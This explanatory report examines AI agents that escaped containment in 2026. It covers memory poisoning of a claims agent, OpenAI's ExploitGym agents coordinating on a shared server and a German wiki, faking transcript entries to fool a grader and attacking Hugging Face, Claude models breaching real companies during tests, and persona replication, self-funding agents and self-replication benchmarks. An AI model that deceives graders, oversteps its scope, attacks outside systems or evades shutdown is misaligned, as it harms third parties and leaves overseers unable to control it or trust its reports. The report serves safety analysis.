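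The researchers then built a simulated agent with LangChain to decide welfare claims. Partway through a run of 40 claims, they put one false policy note into its memory. From then on the agent wrongly refused every eligible applicant the note targeted. This happened with a small open-weight model and with two larger commercial ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o.

In these tests, a filter that checked each note's source and wording before storing it removed the effect in all three models, and took about 0.016 milliseconds per note with the small one. Under a more complicated benefits policy, however, the filter still left about 17% of the targeted decisions corrupted with GPT-4o-mini. A gate that allowed only listed tools and file locations stopped all 100 forbidden actions.

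The filter relies on fixed patterns of wording, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that rephrased text could get past it. They ran their experiments on only one toolkit, LangChain, and toolkits change quickly. They also offer a proof that checking both actions and memory is enough to stop a single bad note from causing a lasting violation. The proof assumes that the memory check rejects every bad note, which is hard to achieve.

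The audit is good evidence that popular toolkits left memory unguarded in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence of structural failure, because developers can add the missing check, which runs in a fraction of a millisecond. The check covers the agent's own memory and its pending actions. It can block an outgoing email but can't control what the recipient's agent does with an email already sent.

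## What happened when agents left their test environments in 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to write to one another, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. These agents were working on a real company's network, not with the simulated islands and welfare claims used in the experiments on agent memory. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day, based on the agents' messages and about 1,300 of their transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

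### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to get a secret string called the flag. Some of the weaknesses can't be used to get it. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved as intended, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

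OpenAI wanted to know the models' full ability, so it had switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with attacks. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents needed ordinary software packages for their work, so OpenAI let them fetch these from a shared internal server. Users could see each other's activity on the server, and an agent with permission to install packages could also leave text there.

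### The boards before July

Agents began leaving notes on the server during training in the spring. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed guessed that another agent might have it, and left a request: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI points out that the agents didn't exploit a vulnerability to leave them, because they used credentials it had given them. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly with the help of tips in the notes. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time.

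OpenAI had another chance to step in on 27 June, when the alert described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led responders to the message board. On-call staff let the evaluation continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders found signs that agents had taken administrator-level control, took the server offline on 5 July and replaced it with a fresh one on 6 July, which erased the old messages. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

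By the afternoon of 8 July the agents had a new message board. Judging from the transcripts, it seems to have been started from scratch, though the agents could in principle have saved the old messages and restored them. An agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 started the board that most others would use. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed other agents' activity on the server and worked out that it could leave them a message. It didn't know about a smaller board that other agents had started a few hours earlier.

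OpenAI attributes the board's return partly to training. The research model had trained while the old board was in use, and training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. If this is right, clearing the server removed the notes, but the tendency to write them remained in the model's weights. Takashita's inventory omits this route because it lists what an agent's tools leave behind, and here the developer's own training carried the behaviour forward. However, OpenAI fully controlled this route, and by 25 July it had stopped both training and running the model.

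### Four days in July

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They had set up personal mailboxes and rules about who could change shared files. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

Within hours the agents had also worked out how to produce the flag for any task, which was all they needed for a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning that the grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's setup apparently included no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares them to students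 who steal an answer key and then hunt for the surveillance footage. Some agents tried falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small faked entries.

The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to learn how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a weakness in the company's systems. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

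Wijk and colleagues had an AI label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The labels overlap, and nobody checked them in detail. OpenAI's account emphasises the search for solutions rather than the grader, but in both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) in July thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is consistent with that aim.

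The transcripts have since contradicted the same article's suggestion that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating. Agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope and carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A few considered alerting a human, but the investigators found none that tried. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

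The attack then faded for reasons that remain unclear. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them. The shutdown can't have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that the intruder was its own agents until 20 July, while investigating a separate alert.

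### What outlasted an agent's run

The board mattered so much because it was on a shared server, outside every agent's sandbox. Technical faults occasionally reset an agent's working environment and erased recent work. Messages on the board survived these resets, and agents seem to have begun backing up their notes there for this reason. One agent built an automatic log of the resets so that the others could study when they happened.

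Agents also took over from one another. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the main board, a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget introduced itself. Investigators call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld part of its name. The older agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent's reasoning shows that it skipped an inspection the older one had already done. PHASEONE[big] later organised hundreds of agents. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that originated with it.

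Some agents left behind small programs that reported to the board after the agents had finished. The investigators counted 351 messages related to this technique, though early attempts set off some false alarms. They also saw that after 13 July, a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first wave's practice of signing messages.

The clearest case of inheritance came on 19 July. OpenAI reports that agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server. The leftover files were enough to do this without a hidden program running in the meantime.

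This is good evidence for half of the structural argument's second premise, that what an agent writes can start or steer later agents. Posts on the board certainly steered agents, but they didn't start any. OpenAI launched every run, and agents that never looked at the board went on with their tasks. Conditions were also unusually favourable to steering, because tens of thousands of agents were running at once, mostly from closely related models with some training in collaboration, and many had the same problem to solve.

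The incident gives less support to the third premise, that the traces are spread among owners who cannot stop everything. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI later took the package server out of the research environment. It could do all this alone because it owned the server. Cleaning up outside OpenAI took cooperation because the agents had stored files and stolen credentials in somebody's account at an outside storage service and had copied private data into public Hugging Face repositories.

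### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues had six days on site over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their data dates from 7 July or later. That scope excluded the boards in May, the events of 19 July and how training produced the behaviour. They couldn't run the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they mark it. They acknowledge that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

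The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Greenblatt called the result a "slop-vestigation". The board's existence, its approximate size and the order of events are fairly certain, because they are based on stored messages and, in part, on OpenAI's separate account. The descriptions of motives and teamwork are less certain, and the investigators warn that the analysis may exaggerate how coordinated the agents were.

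OpenAI's report covers a longer period, but it is a company's account of its own failure, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it. Forlini notes that the report leaves out the prompt the agents received (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

### Notes on other people's websites

Nine days after the two reports, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages on the public web. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 posts under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks. The agents shared test answers and ways around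 their restrictions.

OpenAI confirmed the next day that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had kept quiet about this for weeks. Within days, researchers found at least a dozen more sites.

The wiki comes closer than the package server to what the structural argument describes, because OpenAI could erase its own server but not somebody else's website. When the wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, agents made backup pages, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The deleted pages also survived in the site's edit history, and the researchers later rebuilt them from it. The wiki was working as its owner intended when it accepted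 edits from strangers and kept old versions.

The activity did stop, however. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses had looked at the wiki just before then. If OpenAI then stopped the agents, it still had control over them, although not over their posts.

Agents began their messages on the July board with "zz", a habit Mowshowitz also traces to the wiki. OpenAI says the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident. The habit could have passed from one to the other through training or through web pages that agents read. It could also be a coincidence, since names beginning with "zz" are easy to find at the end of an alphabetical list.

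### Anthropic's incidents and others

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The test machines had internet access after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that ran the tests with it, but Claude had been told in its prompt that they had none.

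| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems installed and ran | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
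| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The software package shows that an agent's output can travel far without the agent. One of the 15 systems it reached belonged to a security company that Claude didn't know existed, and the package sent back that company's credentials. But the package didn't copy itself, and the public registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, before it could spread further.

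In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* also mentions breakouts at Meta and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. In August, Meta was still investigating how its agents had compromised other organisations' systems.

### Configuration error or structure?

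Many security practitioners found this unsurprising. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019, when a misconfigured firewall let a prototype agent out of a co-founder's home network. He said the labs' "fear-mongering" had practitioners rolling their eyes. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), the computer scientist Vishal Misra calls the security of OpenAI's sandboxes "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, attributes the Hugging Face attack to negligence.

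Much of the record supports them. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential, let an evaluation continue after an alert exposed the board, and restarted testing a day after rebuilding the server. It estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's test machines had an open connection that nobody had checked.

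Cotra considers it a "losing battle" to concentrate on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Events in early July fit her view, as OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and within days agents got out through one that nobody had known about. Anthropic also came to put more weight on behaviour. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

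Anthropic tested one possible source of such behaviour by training a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating or left room for it. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before that training and several public Claude models misbehaved less.

Cotra's argument still differs slightly from the structural one. She expects breakouts to continue while agents are motivated to cheat, so better training could solve much of the problem. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

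Most of the Hugging Face incident depended on flaws that engineers could repair, so it was not a structural failure. Without the flaws in the package server, the agents would probably not have reached the internet, let alone Hugging Face. The message board looks more like a structural failure, because agents could write on it with only the permissions for installing packages. Even so, OpenAI could have prevented it by giving each agent a separate server, and eventually stopped it by removing the shared one. A test laboratory can cut such connections, but a company whose agents have to work together can't cut them all. Hugging Face itself hosts message boards for agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised" by the collusion.

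The cases that best support a structural explanation are therefore the wiki, where the text was on a stranger's website, and the British test, where the agent had internet access by design. Neither case shows agents continuing to operate after their developer decided to stop them.

No case in this record was a full escape. The agents had programs running on Hugging Face's servers and in a container rented by another company's customer, but the models directing those programs ran on OpenAI's machines. The attack largely stopped when most of the runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI's report describes no copying of weights, and Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that both companies' models seemed to be pursuing their assigned tests rather than goals of their own.

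Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, told ABC News that an agent might pay for outside hardware or use it without the owner's knowledge. OpenAI could have switched off its agents at any point in July, but nobody there knew of a reason to during the attack.

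## How can an agent persist across platforms without owning a model?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents stopped when their runs ended, because the models behind them ran on OpenAI's machines. Hyperdimensional's *On the loose*, a newsletter essay about the incident, points out that the agents didn't copy their weights or look for replacement computing power, as they might have if they were trying to survive a shutdown. Stealing weights is difficult because the files are enormous and developers guard them. But most agents never hold the weights of the model they use, so in principle an agent can resume on any computer that has its files and a way to pay for a model.

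### An identity in a few text files

The developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in November 2025. It usually runs on the user's own computer and can manage email and calendars, run programs and use chat apps. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as designed to take the initiative instead of waiting for commands. OpenClaw has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one. A handful of text files distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. One of them, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality, values and way of communicating, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a Northeastern University research group. The agent reads this file at the start of every session.

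The LessWrong post *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) puts these files at about 50 kilobytes. Everything else in OpenClaw is free to download. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, which is 20 million times as much as the files. Over a slow home connection, the weights would take more than nine days to upload, while the text files would take about a second, even with a long history attached.

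In the post's harmless example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server. The agent uses her account with a hosting company, and when she wakes up, two agents with the same personality are running. This is called persona replication. The copy has the agent's instructions and memory files but not its weights, and it runs on a rented or downloaded model. The post's concern is copies that nobody supervises. According to the post, these would probably cause harms like those of computer viruses, such as scams, spam and wasted computing power, but would be much less dangerous than a model copying its own weights. This was a forecast in March 2026, and the post reports no case of such agents spreading out of control.

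An OpenClaw agent isn't tied to one developer's model. Bau Lab (2026) ran six of them, at least some on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and they acted across sessions without a human approving each action. It's less clear whether a character stays the same when the model changes. In *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026), a chatbot persona directed its own transfer onto GPT-4o and, less faithfully, onto the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The persona's own account of what to preserve worked better than the researchers' selection. But the persona had help from a more capable model, and the transfer used fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights through further training. So the result doesn't show that text files alone can carry a character between models.

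### Stopping one copy and stopping the next

Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. In February 2026 it began deleting her email anyway and ignored the messages she sent from her phone. She had to rush to her computer to stop it, which worked because the agent was running on that machine. Krebs on Security reports that an attack on the coding assistant Cline installed OpenClaw on thousands of other systems without their owners' knowledge or consent. A human attacker arranged this, and an owner who noticed the copy could still remove it.

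Stopping a running copy achieves little if somebody can start another from the same files. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) models groups of agents that share credentials and infrastructure, and concludes that a lasting stop must limit both the running agent and the authority to recreate it. In the model, a stop order prevented every violation only if it also covered the agent's successors, required proof of where each new agent came from, and blocked activity whenever the check itself failed. These conditions also obstructed some legitimate restarts. A data centre operator could impose the conditions on its own machines, but nobody could impose them on every laptop, code repository and inbox that might hold 50 kilobytes of text.

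### Agents that would pay for themselves

An OpenClaw agent normally depends on an owner who pays its bills. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, ask what would follow if it didn't. A self-sovereign agent, in their definition, has four properties:

- *Operational independence*: it works without real-time human oversight.
- *Resource autonomy*: it obtains and spends enough money or computing power to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
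- *Persistence*: it can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- *Adaptive capability*: it can change its strategies or tools when conditions change.

Three mechanisms would produce these properties. First, the agent earns money. It can support itself if its expected revenue over a given period at least covers its costs, including model use, other tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Second, it moves between hosts. With the money it earns, it can rent more machines and set up copies there, and its lineage continues if copies are made faster than they are removed, as in the fourth premise of the structural argument. Third, it changes itself. When it notices falling profits or more frequent bans, it tries a change and reverses it if the results are worse.

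Qu and colleagues arrange these abilities into four levels. A level 1 agent runs on a sponsor's money, and the sponsor can stop it by ending the process or revoking its credentials. A level 2 agent pays its own bills but still runs on one host, which can switch it off however much money the agent has. Level 3 adds copies on other hosts, and level 4 adds self-modification.

A developer who wants to profit from such agents may keep some control over them. If all the copies share one wallet with the developer, the developer can cut off their funds by withdrawing the money. Giving each copy its own wallet removes both that control and the developer's income. Qu and colleagues expect that arrangements that pay the developer will appear first. In one of these, each copy keeps a private wallet and sends the developer only its surplus, so even a profit-seeking developer might not be able to cut off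 its funds.

They acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote in April 2026, but they consider one possible in the near term because each component already exists separately.

### Programs their authors cannot stop

Some of these components come from cryptocurrency. A blockchain is a shared record that thousands of computers each keep and check independently. A smart contract is a program stored in that record. All the computers run it and compare results, so no one person, not even its author, can alter or delete it unless the author built in a way to do so.

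In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) give the example of Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that obscures where cryptocurrency has come from. In 2024, a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the contracts kept running. Hu and Rong call this an incapacitation gap, in which the authorities can identify the responsible person but gain no power over the program. They distinguish it from an accountability gap, in which there is no identifiable person. Sanctions still reduced the use of Tornado Cash sharply, because companies that connected people to it complied.

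Tornado Cash contains no AI. A large language model needs too much computation for thousands of computers to repeat every step, so an agent's model has to run somewhere else. Sealed hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that hides a program and its data even from the machine's owner. An agent running there can create the keys to its wallet and accounts without its deployer ever seeing them. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which program is running. *Setting your pet rock free* describes how Nous Research used this hardware for TEE_HEE, an agent with sole control of its own account on the social network X. The aim was to prove that no human was secretly operating it.

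The remaining component is a marketplace where people rent out their machines for cryptocurrency and software, rather than a company, matches buyers to sellers. The deployer of an agent built from all three components may have no password to revoke and no hosting company to call.

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes such an agent's independence as a matter of degree that depends on the systems it runs on. Each layer adds protection, but the agent remains exposed to a failure at any of them. Sealed hardware stops a machine's owner from reading or altering the program, but the owner can still unplug the machine. The agent then needs another machine, and unless its keys are stored elsewhere, it may lose its money too.

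### What happened to Spore.fun's agents

Spore.fun, which launched in December 2024, is the best-documented attempt to combine these components. Its developers, Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team, wanted agents to earn their own money and either reproduce or die out. Each agent issues a cryptocurrency token and promotes it on X. The proceeds pay for sealed hardware on Phala's network. If the token's total market value reaches $500,000, the agent may create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token misses that target by a deadline, such as 14 days, the agent is meant to shut itself down.

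*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a four-month study of the project, based on 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced transactions and interviews with two core developers. The reproduction rule worked as intended, producing two children in the second generation, then six, four and one in the next three. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were gone, but the original agent remained, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

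Automated bots and human speculators watched the public wallets that funded new agents and bought up each new token the moment it appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. This wiped out what the study calls Generation 1. The developers patched the launch process twice to protect later generations. People on X also found that they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending the insult over and over until it filled the agent's memory.

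Copies of a persona may soon begin to behave differently. Adam and Eve, the two second-generation agents, started with identical code. About two weeks later, Adam was rejecting any human involvement in the design of its offspring, while Eve was welcoming it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the memories each agent had stored from its conversations and to chance in the model's output.

It is unclear whether anyone could have stopped these agents from outside. In both 2026 papers, Hu and Rong write that even the original developers cannot terminate them. But their 2025 case study, which *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* cites for its account of Spore.fun, describes a "kill switch" that let the developers end any agent at will. The developers may have removed the switch later, but the case study is the more direct source, and according to it, Spore.fun did have a central point of control.

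### Agents whose owners have gone

An owner can lose control of an agent unintentionally. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) consider an agent whose owner dies, loses the keys, or belongs to an online collective whose members drift away. The blockchain doesn't show whether an inactive owner is dead or just asleep. The agent goes on trading and paying its bills, but nobody checks whether it still does what its owner wanted. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, after domestic animals that establish populations in the wild.

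They argue that an agent of this kind can't die, only go bankrupt. When its wallet is empty it freezes, and anyone who adds money can revive it, even decades later. This is true of the smart contract, as long as people keep the blockchain running. It is less convincing for the agent as a whole, because by then the provider may have withdrawn the model it used and the machine that held its memory may be gone.

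The paper is a work of speculative design. Its central proposal, a rule that every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir, is written as a fictional technical standard dated 2035. Hu and Fangting also describe ways to get around it. Criminals could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and an agent could hire people to pass identity checks on its behalf and so become its own heir. Today, websites can stop listing an agent's token and the issuers of some cryptocurrencies can freeze its funds, but these measures only isolate the agent and do not delete it.

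Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about agents in general in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They write that once a self-sustaining population of agents is loose on the open internet, no party can enforce a shutdown across all the systems it uses, though each operator can halt activity on its own platform. Stock exchanges already have automatic trading halts, and security teams already coordinate their responses to attacks, so the elements of a joint halt are familiar. But no standards body has brought the operators together, and it is unclear whether an operator that triggered a wider halt would have legal protection. The population Reid and colleagues describe is a future possibility, and governments and companies could close these gaps.

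### What the agents depend on

The table compares a persona agent like OpenClaw with a Spore.fun agent. Both are working systems.

| Dependency | OpenClaw agent | Spore.fun agent | Who can cut it | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Usually a provider's, sometimes an open-weight one | A model on Phala's sealed hardware | The provider or whoever runs the model | Another provider, or an open-weight model |
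| Host | The owner's computer or a rented server | Machines in Phala's network | The machine's owner or the hosting company | Another host |
| Money | The owner's card or account | Proceeds from its token | Banks and card companies; traders who stop buying | Cryptocurrency, donations or paid work |
| Accounts | The owner's email, chat and cloud accounts | An account on X | The platform | A new account or another platform |
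| Human helpers | The owner | Developers who repair it and people who buy its token | The helpers themselves | Other people, whether paid or sympathetic |

A fully self-sovereign agent, which is so far only a proposal, would need a working fallback in every row. Moltbunker advertised a network on which agents could host copies of themselves. It might have supplied a fallback for the second row, but *Personality Self-Replicators* describes it as a likely cryptocurrency scam.

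### Do many owners mean that nobody can stop it?

The structural argument's third premise is that the systems an agent writes to belong to many parties, none of whom can stop everything. But depending on many parties can also make an agent fragile. As an invented example, suppose each of the five dependencies in the table has a 90% chance of lasting a month. An agent that needs all five and has no fallbacks has a 0.9^5, or 59%, chance of surviving the month and about a 0.2% chance of surviving a year. If it has one independent fallback for each, and replaces any that it uses up, its chance of surviving the month rises to 0.99^5, or 95%, and the year to 55%. Having many owners therefore protects an agent only if it can replace any of them. The fallbacks also have to be independent. If the large providers all banned an agent at once, it would lose both its model and its fallback.

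Model providers can ban accounts. *Personality Self-Replicators* observed in March that only the most sophisticated models could run an agent for long, which would have given a few companies great power over such agents. Bau Lab's use of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, suggests that this power was already limited. A banned agent can switch to such a model, but it then needs a powerful machine to run it on or a company that rents out access. A ban therefore costs the agent money and may make it less capable, but doesn't necessarily shut it down.

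Bot detection mostly limits what agents can reach. X requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and since April 2025 it has prohibited inauthentic accounts. These limits matter a great deal to an agent whose income depends on attention. For example, X could at any time have suspended the account of Truth Terminal, an AI persona that received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. But Reid and colleagues note that capable agents increasingly pass the tests meant to tell humans from machines. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 human owners.

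Money is a more serious obstacle. All of Spore.fun's offspring failed, even though novelty tokens had been doing very well in that market. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week before any other expenses. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of freelance projects, they reported that the best agents completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. That figure is out of date, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. An agent would still have to find clients and make a profit, and Fable 5.2 is a closed model that its provider can refuse to serve. But lack of ability is now a weaker reason to expect self-funding to fail.

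Every agent also needs somebody's machine to run on. The machine's owner can turn the agent off, but only if they know it is there. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that a quiet agent on a rented server would look like any other web program that calls a model. If the hardware is sealed, the owner can't inspect the program at all. The people who can stop the agent may then not be the people who know it needs stopping, a problem that the experts at the Valencia workshop also raised.

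The third premise looks false, or at least unproven, for the working systems. Yue could stop her agent at her computer, and Spore.fun's developers apparently had a switch. The premise is more plausible for a persona's files, because nobody can recall every copy of a short text. But a copied file does nothing until it has a host and a model, and at present a person usually supplies both. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a project called Automaton, whose creator wants to release self-replicating agents into the wild. An agent with a supporter like that doesn't have to earn money or pass as human, because the supporter can pay its bills, open its accounts and restart it after each shutdown.

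## Can a model copy itself onto other machines and keep running?

OpenClaw and Spore.fun agents both need somebody else to run their models. An agent could do without that help if it found a machine, copied its own weights there and ran them. Self-replication means that an agent produces a working copy of itself that can also replicate.

### Five stages, from weights to upkeep

METR set out how this might happen in its rogue replication threat model of 2024. The route it described can be divided into five stages:

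1. *Obtain weights.* A thief could take them, a developer could publish them, or the model could copy them out of its developer's data centre.
2. *Obtain computing power.* The model could rent machines, buy them or break into them.
3. *Start a copy.* The model has to move very large files to the new machine and install software that suits its processor and operating system.
4. *Stay running.* The copy has to survive crashes, restarts and owners who notice it.
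5. *Pay for what it needs, or take it.* A rented machine costs money every hour. The owner of a hijacked machine pays the electricity bill without knowing why it has gone up.

METR found no decisive barrier to a sufficiently capable model copying itself onto other machines and continuing to run. Such a model might fund itself through scams and spread across many small, hidden sites. METR still said it was not prioritizing the scenario, although it thought some of the abilities involved also mattered for other threats.

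The main argument for ranking self-replication low is that an escaped population would have far fewer chips than laboratories that can buy them openly, so it would struggle to keep up with them. A model that could survive outside its developer's systems could probably also do more harm from inside them, using access the developer had already given it. Anthropic seems to have lowered its ranking as well. The website Live in the Future reports that the company dropped self-replication from the thresholds in its safety policy in early 2026.

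The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland et al., 2025) tested five leading models on the separate skills a model needs to copy itself and keep running. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, covered getting resources, exfiltrating model weights, copying onto new machines, and staying there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would meet it.

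The models could start copies on cloud services and get model weights past simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies require and to set up an agent that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five models was a credible threat yet, but that models could soon gain the remaining abilities.

### Copies on the same machine

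Researchers at Fudan University tested the third stage almost in isolation. They gave each model software for running commands on a machine that already held its weights, and told it to replicate. A trial succeeded if a second, separate copy ended up running and worked like the original. In 2025 they reported that 11 of 32 AI systems had done this at least once, including some with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer.

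The result attracted attention because several large AI companies had listed self-replication among the most serious risks. But the models were doing fairly ordinary computer administration. They copied files, started a program, read the error messages and tried again. They didn't have to find a machine, get into it or pay for it. Some of the prompts also told the models to avoid being killed, so the trials are better evidence that the models can copy themselves than that they are inclined to.

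Passing this test now means little by itself, because coding agents routinely install and run software. But early passes did show that a model needs no special ability to start a copy of itself when it has access to its weights and a suitable machine.

### Copies on other people's machines

In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, added the step of breaking in. Its agents had to get into another computer, install a model there and start it. They faced three targets with different weaknesses and weren't told in advance what those were. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the leading models succeeded 81% of the time in the new tests, up from 6% a year earlier.

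These were easy targets. According to Live in the Future, each ran a web application with a flaw that a competent administrator would have fixed, and each had a processor suitable for running a model. The agents had explicit instructions to replicate, and the test software automatically approved all their commands. The 81% is therefore the success rate against badly maintained machines with the right hardware, which an agent on the internet would first have to find.

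The top score also doesn't quite show a model copying itself. It came from an Anthropic model, whose weights Palisade doesn't have, so the agent must have been installing some other model.

In the same study, Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, copied itself in a chain from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. A successful hop took about 50 minutes on average. This result is smaller but more relevant to self-replication, because the model that did the work was also the one copied, and it never needed its developer's servers. The Decoder notes that crossing a border was no harder for the agent than moving between machines in one region, while the authorities trying to stop it would have to deal with several legal systems.

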